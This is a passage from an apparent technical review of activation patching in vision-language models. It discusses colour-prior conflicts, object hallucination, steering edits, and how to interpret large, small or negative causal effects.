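| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 42% | 78 | 77 |
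| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 52% | 73 | 73 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 57% | 84 | 84 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 60% | 68 | 67 |
| InternVL2-8B | 66% | 63 | 51 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 82 | 57 |

The image tokens keep at least 97% of the effect in every model except InternVL2-8B (81%) and Qwen2-VL-7B (70%). The paper attributes the difference to architecture and says that scale removes it. Patch depth is a simpler explanation. The two exceptions have the latest crossovers, by which point more of the colour information may have moved to the text positions. Their larger versions cross over earlier, at 37% and 57% depth. Patching all the models at the same relative depths would distinguish between the two explanations.

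These patches show how the colour reaches a correct answer, but none of them explains a wrong one. A patch can flip "blue" to "yellow" only if the model's original output was "blue". When the model already outputs "yellow" for the blue banana, the ordinary image produces the same answer, so there is no difference to transfer. The evidence about errors therefore comes only from the probes and distances.

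### The same image with a different question

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* keeps the altered image and changes the question from "What color is this strawberry here?" to "What color is a strawberry usually?". In models with a causal mask, visual positions that precede the question have identical hidden states in both runs, so patching them would change nothing. The study's PaliGemma models are an exception because they let the image and the question attend to each other. The runs differ only in the question and in what the model computes from it. The last position is a sensible place to patch because its state must come to favour one colour over the other at some layer. Patching it after the final layer is guaranteed to reproduce the other run's answer, but patching it at earlier layers or patching single attention heads is not.

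The study covers five models from the Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-NeXT and PaliGemma 2 families. For each model, it uses only the images where the model answered the "here" question with the shown colour and the "usually" question with the usual colour, which left 73 to 212 of 467 images. Most of the effect built up over 7 to 16 layers, starting 52 to 76% of the way through the model. Patching the "here" run into the "usually" run changed half of the answers 3 to 19 layers earlier than the reverse patch did.

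Only 2.5 to 4.8% of attention heads stood out. The study then zeroed the outputs of the 8 to 24 heads per model that promoted the source run's answer. This changed 68 to 96% of the answers to the "usually" question, but only 0.8 to 7.5% of those to the "here" question. The paper concludes that models answer from the image by default and need a few heads to answer from knowledge instead. A single head changed 59% of the "usually" answers in the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma, while no single head changed more than about 9% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

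Part of this asymmetry may come from counting changed answers. Suppose "red" leads "blue" by 1 logit when the question says "usually", "blue" leads by 5 when it says "here", and the heads add 2 to the lead in both cases. Removing the heads then changes the first answer but not the second, although they contributed equally to both. The "usually" answers were probably more fragile, since the models got only 18 to 56% of them right on altered images. But fragility can't fully explain the asymmetry, because removing the heads that opposed the patched answer changed at most 19% of them. Reporting the change in the logit difference after each removal would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

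The results also depend on how the heads are selected. In a robustness check, the study selected heads by changing the image and keeping the question fixed. Removing these heads changed 41% of the "here" answers and 1% of the "usually" answers in the smaller Qwen model. In LLaVA-NeXT, it changed 32% and 4%. The asymmetry reversed in these two models and the larger Qwen model, but not in PaliGemma. The paper stresses that even 41% is below the 68 to 96% in the main experiment. It seems safer to conclude only that heads selected for their response to the word "usually" matter mainly when the question contains it.

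The heads are not specific to colour. The study repeated the selection on 17 to 33 images per model from WHOOPS!, a collection of pictures that defy common sense, and found most of the same heads. Removing the newly selected group changed 38 to 59% of the knowledge-based answers and 4 to 14% of the image-based ones.

Using the logit lens, Golovanevsky and colleagues found a different order, in which the usual colour tends to rise first and the shown colour overtakes it in the last layers. But the two studies used different cases. Golovanevsky and colleagues included images on which the model wrongly answered the "most" question with the shown colour, which therefore had to win by the end. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* excluded those images. Also, a logit at an intermediate layer shows only what the language head would decode at that layer, and later layers may not use that information.

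Removing the knowledge-related heads when a model calls the blue banana "yellow" would directly test the override explanation, but neither study does this. If the answer changed to "blue", the visual tokens must already have carried the colour.

### Objects that are not in the image

A model can also contradict an image by reporting an absent object. Liu and colleagues studied this error in five models from four families, using yes/no questions from the adversarial part of POPE, which ask about absent objects that often appear together with the ones in the image. They added noise to the visual tokens, restored one attention or feed-forward component at a time, and compared the effects on correct answers with those on false "yes" answers. They found 26 to 48 components per model whose effects differed between the two groups. They call the components with larger effects on correct answers the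 grounding pathway, and those with larger effects on false "yes" answers the hallucination pathway.

To test the second pathway, they multiplied the outputs of its components by a factor such as 0.5. On 400 new questions per model, this reduced false "yes" answers by 40 to 76% and lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. In LLaVA-1.6, they had to restrict the change to the ten strongest components because scaling all 30 lowered accuracy by 9 points. Scaling the same number of random components tended to increase the errors slightly.

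Some of the improvement may be a shift towards answering "no". Accuracy on yes/no questions counts both false "yes" and false "no" answers, so if false "yes" answers fall and accuracy doesn't rise, the model must be denying more objects that are present. The absolute numbers are also small. LLaVA-1.6's 40% reduction is a drop from 5.0% to 3.0%, or at most eight answers out of 400.

Liu and colleagues also found that restoring grounding components helped the correct answer on one group of questions and hurt it on the other. They infer that the model's bias had redirected what these components encode in the second group, rather than that visual evidence was missing or weak. But the sign can change without any redirection. Suppose a component carries 20% of the image's effect in every case. If the clean image moves the score from 0 to +4, restoring the component adds 0.8. If the model hallucinates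 and the clean image moves the score from 0 to −2, restoring the same component subtracts 0.4. An encoder that mistook a shadow for a dog would produce the same pattern, because the restored component would carry "dog". This comparison therefore can't distinguish an encoder error from an override.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, used noise and restoration on questions about objects that are present. Using 500 COCO images, they tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen-VL-Chat. They restored attention outputs, feed-forward outputs or hidden states, in one layer and one of seven token groups at a time, and measured how much of the probability of "yes" returned. Restoring attention outputs at the last position had the strongest effects in the middle layers, and attention from that position to the object rose sharply around layer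 15. These results show where the models' processing supports correct answers but, like the colour patches, don't show what goes wrong in incorrect ones.

Another common explanation for hallucination is too little attention to the image. In *Causally-Grounded Dual-Path Attention Intervention for Object Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs*, Yu, Chen and colleagues treat attention to the image and attention to the text as two mediators. Raising attention to the image alone reduced hallucinated objects in captions, but they note that it also shortened the captions. Part of the reduction may come from length, since a shorter caption has less room to mention an absent object. Their full method, which adjusts both kinds of attention layer by layer and contrasts two ways of generating the text, improved a standard hallucination score by 22.9%.

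Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attention, Different Truths*, found that real and hallucinated objects receive equally strong visual attention in the middle to late layers. Increasing attention to the image can still help, even if a lack of it did not cause the error. But this finding suggests that the amount of attention is a poor way to diagnose the error, and it doesn't show what information the attended tokens contained.

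### Choosing where to edit

If patching shows which states carry the colour, it seems natural to edit the same states to correct an answer. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* tested this by subtracting the average hidden state for ordinary images from the average for altered ones and adding a multiple of the difference at every position:

$$h_i^l \leftarrow h_i^l + \alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{altered}}^l - \bar h_{\text{ordinary}}^l)$$

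In InternVL2-8B, editing at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.4 at layers 6 and 13 and 0.3 at layer 26. Accuracy did not change with the edit at layer 19, where whole-sequence patching had flipped 63% of the answers. A second version of the edit, which changed features of a sparse autoencoder, raised accuracy by 3.8 points at layer 3. The paper infers that an edit has to come before the competition between the two colours forms.

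The evidence for this is thin. The gain of 3.8 points means that, out of 293 answers, 14 improved and 3 got worse. The paper also reports the best of five layers, apparently chosen on the same images. In LLaVA-1.5, the simple version worked best at layer 12, the same layer used for patching. The added vector is an average over objects of many colours, so it can't represent "blue". It may represent something like "this object has an unusual colour".

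Golovanevsky and colleagues found much larger effects in later layers. They subtracted the last position's state for the "most" question from its state for the "this" question, averaged the difference over the dataset and added it at the last position. Applied to about four neighbouring layers between 16 and 21, this changed 90 to 94% of colour answers from the usual colour to the shown one. The reverse edit changed 46 to 57% in the opposite direction. These rates are probably optimistic, because the vectors came from the same dataset as the test cases and the table lists the most effective layers. Even so, this bias could not explain such a large difference from the early-layer result.

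The two edits differ in where they act and what they represent. Editing the visual positions can matter only while later layers still use information from those positions, which favours early layers. Editing the last position matters once the answer has begun to form there, because before then later layers can overwrite the edit. One vector represents how the image changed, while the other represents which source of information the question asks for. The best layer for correcting such errors may therefore depend on the position and the kind of change.

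Patching a complete cut set can't help to find it, because every layer gets the same score. Effects of separate positions or components can at least rank candidates. Li and colleagues use them directly. They take the last position's attention outputs $a^k$ from the layers with the highest recovery rates $R_k$ and add them to the outputs of later layers:

$$\tilde a^{\,l} = a^l + \lambda \sum_{k<l} R_k\, a^k$$

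Li and colleagues do the same with feed-forward outputs and rescale each result to its original length. Each later hidden state already contains $a^k$ as one of its terms, so the method gives the middle layers more weight and the later layers' own outputs less. They report consistent improvements on five benchmarks in five models. These improvements could be attributed to the recovery rates only if injecting outputs from layers with low rates at the same strength produced a smaller gain.

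Liu and colleagues' random control is the better model for such a test. They also selected components by comparing right and wrong answers, so the selection targeted the error they wanted to correct. But the edit didn't transfer to every kind of error. On another benchmark, AMBER, it reduced false claims about relations between objects by 36 to 47% in three of the five models, but false claims about attributes fell noticeably in only two, by 17 and 23%. The components to edit for a question about whether a fork is present may differ from those for a question about a banana's colour.

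### What would show an encoder failure

In the extreme case, the encoder would give the same output for a blue banana and a yellow one. The language model in a system like LLaVA-1.5 would then receive the same visual input for both, so the total effect of changing the colour would be zero. A partial failure is more likely, in which the colour signal is too weak or too distorted for the language model to use.

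To test whether an error arises before the language model, a researcher could train a probe to classify colour from the connector's output, using objects without a typical colour, such as cars and mugs. The researcher could then apply the probe to images of blue bananas whose colour the model got wrong. If the probe classified them as blue, the encoder had captured the colour. If it classified them as yellow or did no better than chance, but still classified correctly the bananas that the model got right, the error probably arose in the encoder or the connector. That result would also blur the distinction between visual errors and errors caused by prior associations, because CLIP was trained on captioned images and may itself have learned to associate bananas with yellow.

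A probe might miss a colour that the language model can use, so interventions should back up a negative probe result. If the colour never reached the language model, removing the knowledge-related heads should not make it answer "blue", but replacing the colour information in the visual tokens with that of an equally blue mug should. The second test isn't enough by itself, because a stronger colour signal could also produce "blue" when the original colour had arrived but was overridden.

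LLaVA-1.5-7B provides the strongest existing evidence for an encoder failure. On images where the model favoured the usual colour, the hidden states for the altered and ordinary versions were 16% closer together than on the other images ($p = 0.002$, or 0.02 after correcting for tests on ten models). But this result rests on 33 images, and the probes were equally confident in both groups. The 13-billion-parameter version showed the opposite pattern. The distances were also measured inside the language model, so the difference might have arisen after the encoder.

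Liu and colleagues' result for attributes is weak evidence for the same conclusion. They suggest that attribute errors may come from imprecise visual features, although other components of the language model could equally be responsible. Small objects are a more promising place to look for encoder failures, since LLaVA often named the wrong colour for Fan and colleagues' single-patch objects. Visual CounterFact shows each object alone on a white background, which makes its colour very easy to encode, so encoder failures may be more common in ordinary photographs than in these experiments.

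## What does a large, small or negative effect show?

A researcher can test a group of visual tokens in two directions. Copying the group's source values into the base run tests sufficiency, and the indirect effect of doing so is the group's gain. Copying its base values into the source run tests necessity, and the group's loss is how far the output falls back. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) points out that sufficiency and necessity do not imply each other.

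### A large effect

A large gain from patching one group of tokens doesn't show that only that group carries the information. With their wider selection of tokens for Qwen2.5-VL, Niu and colleagues restored 91% of the effect by patching the changed top of a bar and 42% by patching the unchanged lower part. These add up to 133%, but patching the whole bar restored only 95%, so the two parts overlap in the tokens they include, in what those tokens carry, or in both.

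A component late in the computation can have a large gain because its output already includes the results of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a language model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. If the base prompt consists of random words, patching the neuron's output restores "Prize", but patching the head's output has no effect because "Peace" is still missing. The loss, however, is large for the head, the neuron and both words.

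A patch can also produce a large effect by damaging the computation. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the source run and −4 in the base run. If a damaging patch leaves both words equally likely, the logit difference is 0, which counts as a restoration of 0.5 even though the patch conveyed nothing about the image. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking each answer's score separately. A patch that conveys the source answer should make that answer more probable, whereas a damaging patch may only make the base answer less probable.

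### The gain from the rest determines the loss

In LLaVA-1.5, the language model receives the image only through the visual tokens. Let $A$ be some of these tokens, $R$ all the others, and $g(A, R)$ the output for a fixed prompt. The gain from $R$ and the loss from $A$ are

$$G(R) = g(A_b, R_s) - g(A_b, R_b), \qquad L(A) = g(A_s, R_s) - g(A_b, R_s)$$

To measure $G(R)$, the researcher starts with the base run and inserts the source values of $R$. To measure $L(A)$, the researcher starts with the source run and inserts the base values of $A$. Both procedures give the language model the same input, $(A_b, R_s)$, so they produce the same output. That output cancels when the two equations are added:

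$$L(A) + G(R) = g(A_s, R_s) - g(A_b, R_b) = \mathrm{TE}$$

The loss from $A$ is therefore the total effect minus the gain from everything else. In the banana example, the total effect was 5 and the surrounding tokens had a gain of 4, so the object tokens had a loss of 1.

It follows that "the object's tokens are necessary" and "the background is not sufficient" can describe the same measurement, in which case a study that reports both has only one piece of evidence. The identity also covers ablation with a mean vector, as long as every visual token in the base run holds that vector. When Schaumlöffel and colleagues replaced the object's tokens, LLaVA-7B still named 19.4% of the objects. Inserting only the background tokens into an otherwise average input would have given the same result.

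The identity holds wherever $A$ and $R$ together form a cut set.

### Shares that don't add up to 100%

The simplest cases have two visual tokens. In an OR case, either token is enough for the source answer. An AND case requires both. In an additive case, each token contributes half, whatever the other one contains.

| Case | Gain from each token | Loss from each token | Sum of gains | Sum of losses | Shapley share of each |
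|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 100% | 0% | 200% | 0% | 50% |
| AND | 0% | 100% | 0% | 200% | 50% |
| Additive | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

The last column uses a method that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the proceeds of joint work. The researcher patches the tokens one after another, records how much each adds and averages over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\big]$$

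Here $n$ is the number of tokens, $v(S)$ is the gain from patching the set $S$, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of tokens before token $i$ in the order $\pi$. For two groups, the Shapley value is the average of the gain and the loss. The banana's object tokens get (3 + 1)/2 = 2 of the total effect of 5, or 40%, and the surrounding tokens get the other 60%.

Shapley values always add up to the total effect. But they are the same in all three rows of the table, so they don't show whether the tokens duplicate each other, depend on each other or work independently. They also depend on how the researcher groups the tokens. If any one of three tokens is enough to produce the whole effect, each gets a third of it. If the researcher merges two of them, the merged group gets half instead of two thirds. For 576 visual tokens there are $2^{576}$ possible sets, so researchers can only sample them, and most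 sets mix the two images in ways not found in any photograph.

Whether effects add up also depends on the score. Suppose two patches each add 2 to a logit difference of −4, and only two words are possible. The probability of the source answer rises from 1.8% to 11.9% with one patch and to 50% with both. Each patch alone adds about 10 percentage points, but together they add 48, which looks like an AND case even though their effects on the logit difference add up exactly. Zhang and Nanda patched neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, with noise as the replacement and probability as the score, and found that the joint effect peaked at 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. Using probability as the score may explain part of that excess.

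### A small effect

A component with a small loss may carry no relevant information, or something else may carry the same information. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so removing one doesn't change the outcome, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. A small gain is also ambiguous, because the component may have a larger effect only when a second component, which still holds its base value, is changed too.

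Mueller recommends intervening in both directions, which detects the OR and AND cases in the table but can miss other effects. For example, three tokens might each indicate a colour, with the model following the majority. Patching one token into the base run leaves the other two in the majority, and so does changing one token in the source run. Each token then has a gain of zero and a loss of zero, and their effect appears only when two are patched together.

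Models can also compensate for an intervention. In some language models, a backup attention head takes over when researchers disable the head that normally performs the task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost contribution. A head that normally contributes 20% of an effect would then seem to contribute 6%, which a small experiment could easily miss.

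It is unclear how often components duplicate each other exactly. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous duplicates in a large language model, and that components behind the same answer usually each contribute measurably to it. Redundancy between whole routes is better established in vision-language models, since Qwen3-VL can use the question's tokens instead when the answer position cannot read the image. Mueller also argues that missing even a few components is a problem, because the omissions will be systematic if models store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others.

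A component with little effect on the answer may still have a large effect on an intermediate step. Mueller studied how Pythia-70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. A previous analysis kept only components that affected the next word, and it included a feature for succession but none of the earlier features that lead to it. When Mueller measured effects on the succession feature instead of on the next word, the analysis also found earlier features for single numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

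### A negative effect

A negative gain means the source activations moved the output away from the source answer. This can happen even when every part of the model works normally, because the patched tokens may conflict with the base tokens around them. In this invented example, a model reads the value of a bar from a chart.

| Bar tokens from | Axis tokens from | Value the model reads |
|---|---|---|
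| Base chart (half the height of the axis) | Base chart (axis ends at 20) | 10 |
| Source chart (a quarter of the height) | Source chart (axis ends at 60) | 15 |
| Source chart | Base chart | 5 |
| Base chart | Source chart | 30 |

The total effect is 5. Patching the bar tokens lowers the value by 5, which is −100% of the total effect, while patching the axis tokens raises it by 20, which is 400%. The model uses both groups correctly, but the shares don't sum to 100% because it multiplies the quantities the two groups represent.

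The patched answer can help distinguish such a conflict from damage, because a damaged model would be unlikely to answer exactly 5. Niu and colleagues ran a similar test with four charts that combined two bar heights with two axis scales. They patched bar tokens, axis tokens or both at the connector's output and compared the scores of the four possible values. When they patched only one group, the value implied by the new combination scored highest in at least 97% of cases in both models.

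They also patched the bar and axis tokens together, taking them either from two separate charts or from one chart with both changes. InternVL3.5 preferred the right value in 99.6% of cases either way. Qwen2.5-VL did so in 99.6% of cases with one chart, but in 90.8% with two. Its bar and axis tokens therefore seem to carry some information about the rest of the chart, which can conflict when the tokens come from different charts.

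Some attention heads lower the score of the correct answer even in ordinary runs, so their negative effects are real and belong in the total. For example, if the helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and the opposing heads subtract 2, the total effect is 4. Patching only the helpful heads restores 6, which is 150% of the total.

A negative score can also be an artefact of how the input was changed. In GPT-2 small, one early attention head helps the model detect that a name occurs twice. This head seemed to harm the answer when Zhang and Nanda added noise to the name, probably because the noise disrupted the head's usual behaviour. It showed no negative effect when they replaced the name with another one.

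### Information that is present but unused

A probe and an activation patch can give opposite results for the same token. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) compared the two layer by layer in a 12-layer vision transformer, an image classifier that writes no text. They trained it to count from 1 to 10 black squares and rectangles, each exactly filling one or three image patches, and it reached 100% accuracy on new images.

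In the main experiment, one image contained objects A and B, and the other contained only A. Huang and Chang patched three kinds of token in both directions, one layer at a time: the tokens at B's location, the tokens of A, and the CLS token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image. They also trained linear probes to read the count from object tokens and the CLS token.

| Token | Layers where patching changes the count | Where a probe can read the count |
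|---|---|---|
| Object B, or the empty patches in its place | Early | Poorly in early layers |
| Object A, present in both images | Middle | Poorly in middle layers, above 90% accuracy in the final layers |
| CLS token | Final | Above 90% from the middle layers |

The result for object A is the most surprising. Copying an object onto itself adds nothing to the image, so A's tokens must contain something about the other object by the middle layers. In the final layers, a probe can decode the count from object tokens almost perfectly, but patching A's tokens no longer changes the answer. Huang and Chang confirmed the general pattern on 20 image pairs.

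The architecture partly explains why object tokens can have little effect. If the classifier reads only the CLS token, as in a standard vision transformer, object tokens after the last layer cannot affect its answer. This means only that the classifier doesn't use them. A vision-language model built on the same encoder still could, because designs like LLaVA-1.5 pass the patch tokens to the language model and leave out the CLS token.

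The weak probe results in the middle layers also don't settle whether tokens there contain useful information about the count. Each probe had to distinguish ten counts after training on about 750 tokens of 768 numbers each, whereas the main patching test only required shifting the answer between 1 and 2. A token could contain enough information to cause that shift without enabling a probe to identify the exact count.

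In a harder test, the source image had four objects and the base image had only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's tokens raised the count from 1 to 2, and adding the tokens of one square raised it to 3, but adding those of two squares never raised it to 4. Huang and Chang take this as evidence that the object tokens hold inaccurate counts. Alternatively, the unpatched tokens may still have indicated one object and lowered the answer.

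### Samples, ratios and averages

Most patching studies keep only the images that the model answers correctly, which can discard much of the data. For their test with four charts, Niu and colleagues generated 10,000 sets and kept the 4,903 in which both models read all four charts correctly. Selection can also change the main reported result. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, LLaVA-NeXT's flip rate is 60% or 82% depending on the selection.

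When researchers average mediation fractions, images with small total effects can dominate the result. Suppose one image has a total effect of 10 and an indirect effect of 5, and another has a total effect of 0.1 and an indirect effect of 0.2. The average of the two fractions is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25. Dividing the average indirect effect by the average total effect gives 2.6/5.05 = 0.51, which describes the data better. Niu and colleagues checked their denominators only against a threshold of one millionth. Their main safeguard was requiring correct answers to both charts, which normally gives the two margins opposite signs.

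Several questions about one image are not independent, so they can provide less information than the same number of questions about different images. Niu and colleagues therefore resampled whole charts as well as single questions. Resampling charts hardly changed their confidence intervals, but it could matter more in a study with few images.

Testing more components produces more false discoveries. LLaVA-7B has 1,024 attention heads. If none of them had any effect and their measured scores followed a normal distribution, about 47 heads would still have scores more than two standard deviations from the mean.

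An average can also hide differences between images. A mean restoration of 0.5 may mean that the patch restores half the effect on every image, or all of it on half the images and none on the rest. With the narrower selection of tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, patching only the changed top of a bar restored on average 86% as much as patching the whole bar, but the median was 94%, so a minority of charts fell well below the typical result. Niu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5 had similar average curves across layers, with a mean correlation of about 0.90, but their results for individual charts matched much less closely.

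To let readers check these possibilities, a study should report:

- the scores of the source, base and patched runs, with each answer shown separately
- the gain and loss for each site, and joint effects for sites that may substitute for each other
- the unclipped distribution of effects across images, as well as the average
- how many images each selection step removed
- how many sites were candidates, and how the chosen ones performed on new images.

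### Effects depend on the comparison

Even a perfectly measured effect concerns only the difference between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre finds components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the prompt finds components that deal with the language. Similarly, comparing images of a blue and a yellow banana cannot show why the model names a colour at all, because it names one for both.

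GPT-2 small has three known attention heads that copy the correct name to the end of a sentence. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name at its second mention, patching found at most one of these heads, but almost every version of the method found all three when they changed the names in the opening clause.

Effects also depend on which parts of the model the researcher treats as variables. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the best choice depends on the goal. Whole layers or attention heads may be enough to locate a behaviour, but each layer or head usually does several things. Directions in activation space are easier to interpret, but researchers have to learn them from data, which introduces its own errors.

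One reply is to state the variables in advance, as causal abstraction does. It begins with a hypothesis such as "the model computes the value from the bar's height and the axis scale", then looks for activations that correspond to each variable. If swapping those activations changes the output as the hypothesis predicts, the hypothesis describes the model at the level of those variables. The test with four charts has this form. Mueller and colleagues caution that several explanations may fit a successful test, and that a failed test doesn't show where the hypothesis is wrong.

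If A causes B and B causes C, A doesn't necessarily cause C. Mueller repeats an example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived without the boulder. Mueller notes that inferring that A causes C is safer when every path from A to C runs through B, as when B is a complete layer.

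Niu and colleagues tested directly whether a chart legend's effect passes through the name of the data series in the prompt. They swapped the colours in the legend, then restored the original legend tokens in an early layer. In Qwen2.5-VL, this restored 97% of the effect, but only 54% when they also reset the series name's tokens to their base values in a deeper layer. In InternVL3.5, the same reset lowered restoration from 91% to 70%. Resetting the category label's tokens instead lowered it by at most 3.5 percentage points. Much of the legend's effect in Qwen2.5-VL therefore passes through the series name. The true share may be higher, because information from the restored legend can reach the name's tokens again after the reset.

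Another reply to Mueller is that these puzzles concern causes that are either present or absent, whereas effects in a network vary in size. Mueller answers that even if one neuron strongly affects a second, and the second strongly affects the output, the first may not strongly affect the output. Researchers also tend to apply a threshold to the effects, which sorts them back into causes and non-causes.

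Mueller still defends interventions, because the main alternatives either struggle to separate causes from correlations or have no clear counterpart in a transformer. Researchers can also manage the dependence on a particular comparison by repeating the experiment with other images and questions. Patching between images of a blue and a yellow banana can show that certain tokens carry that difference in colour. To claim that the same tokens carry colour in general, researchers would need to find similar effects for other colours, objects and questions.
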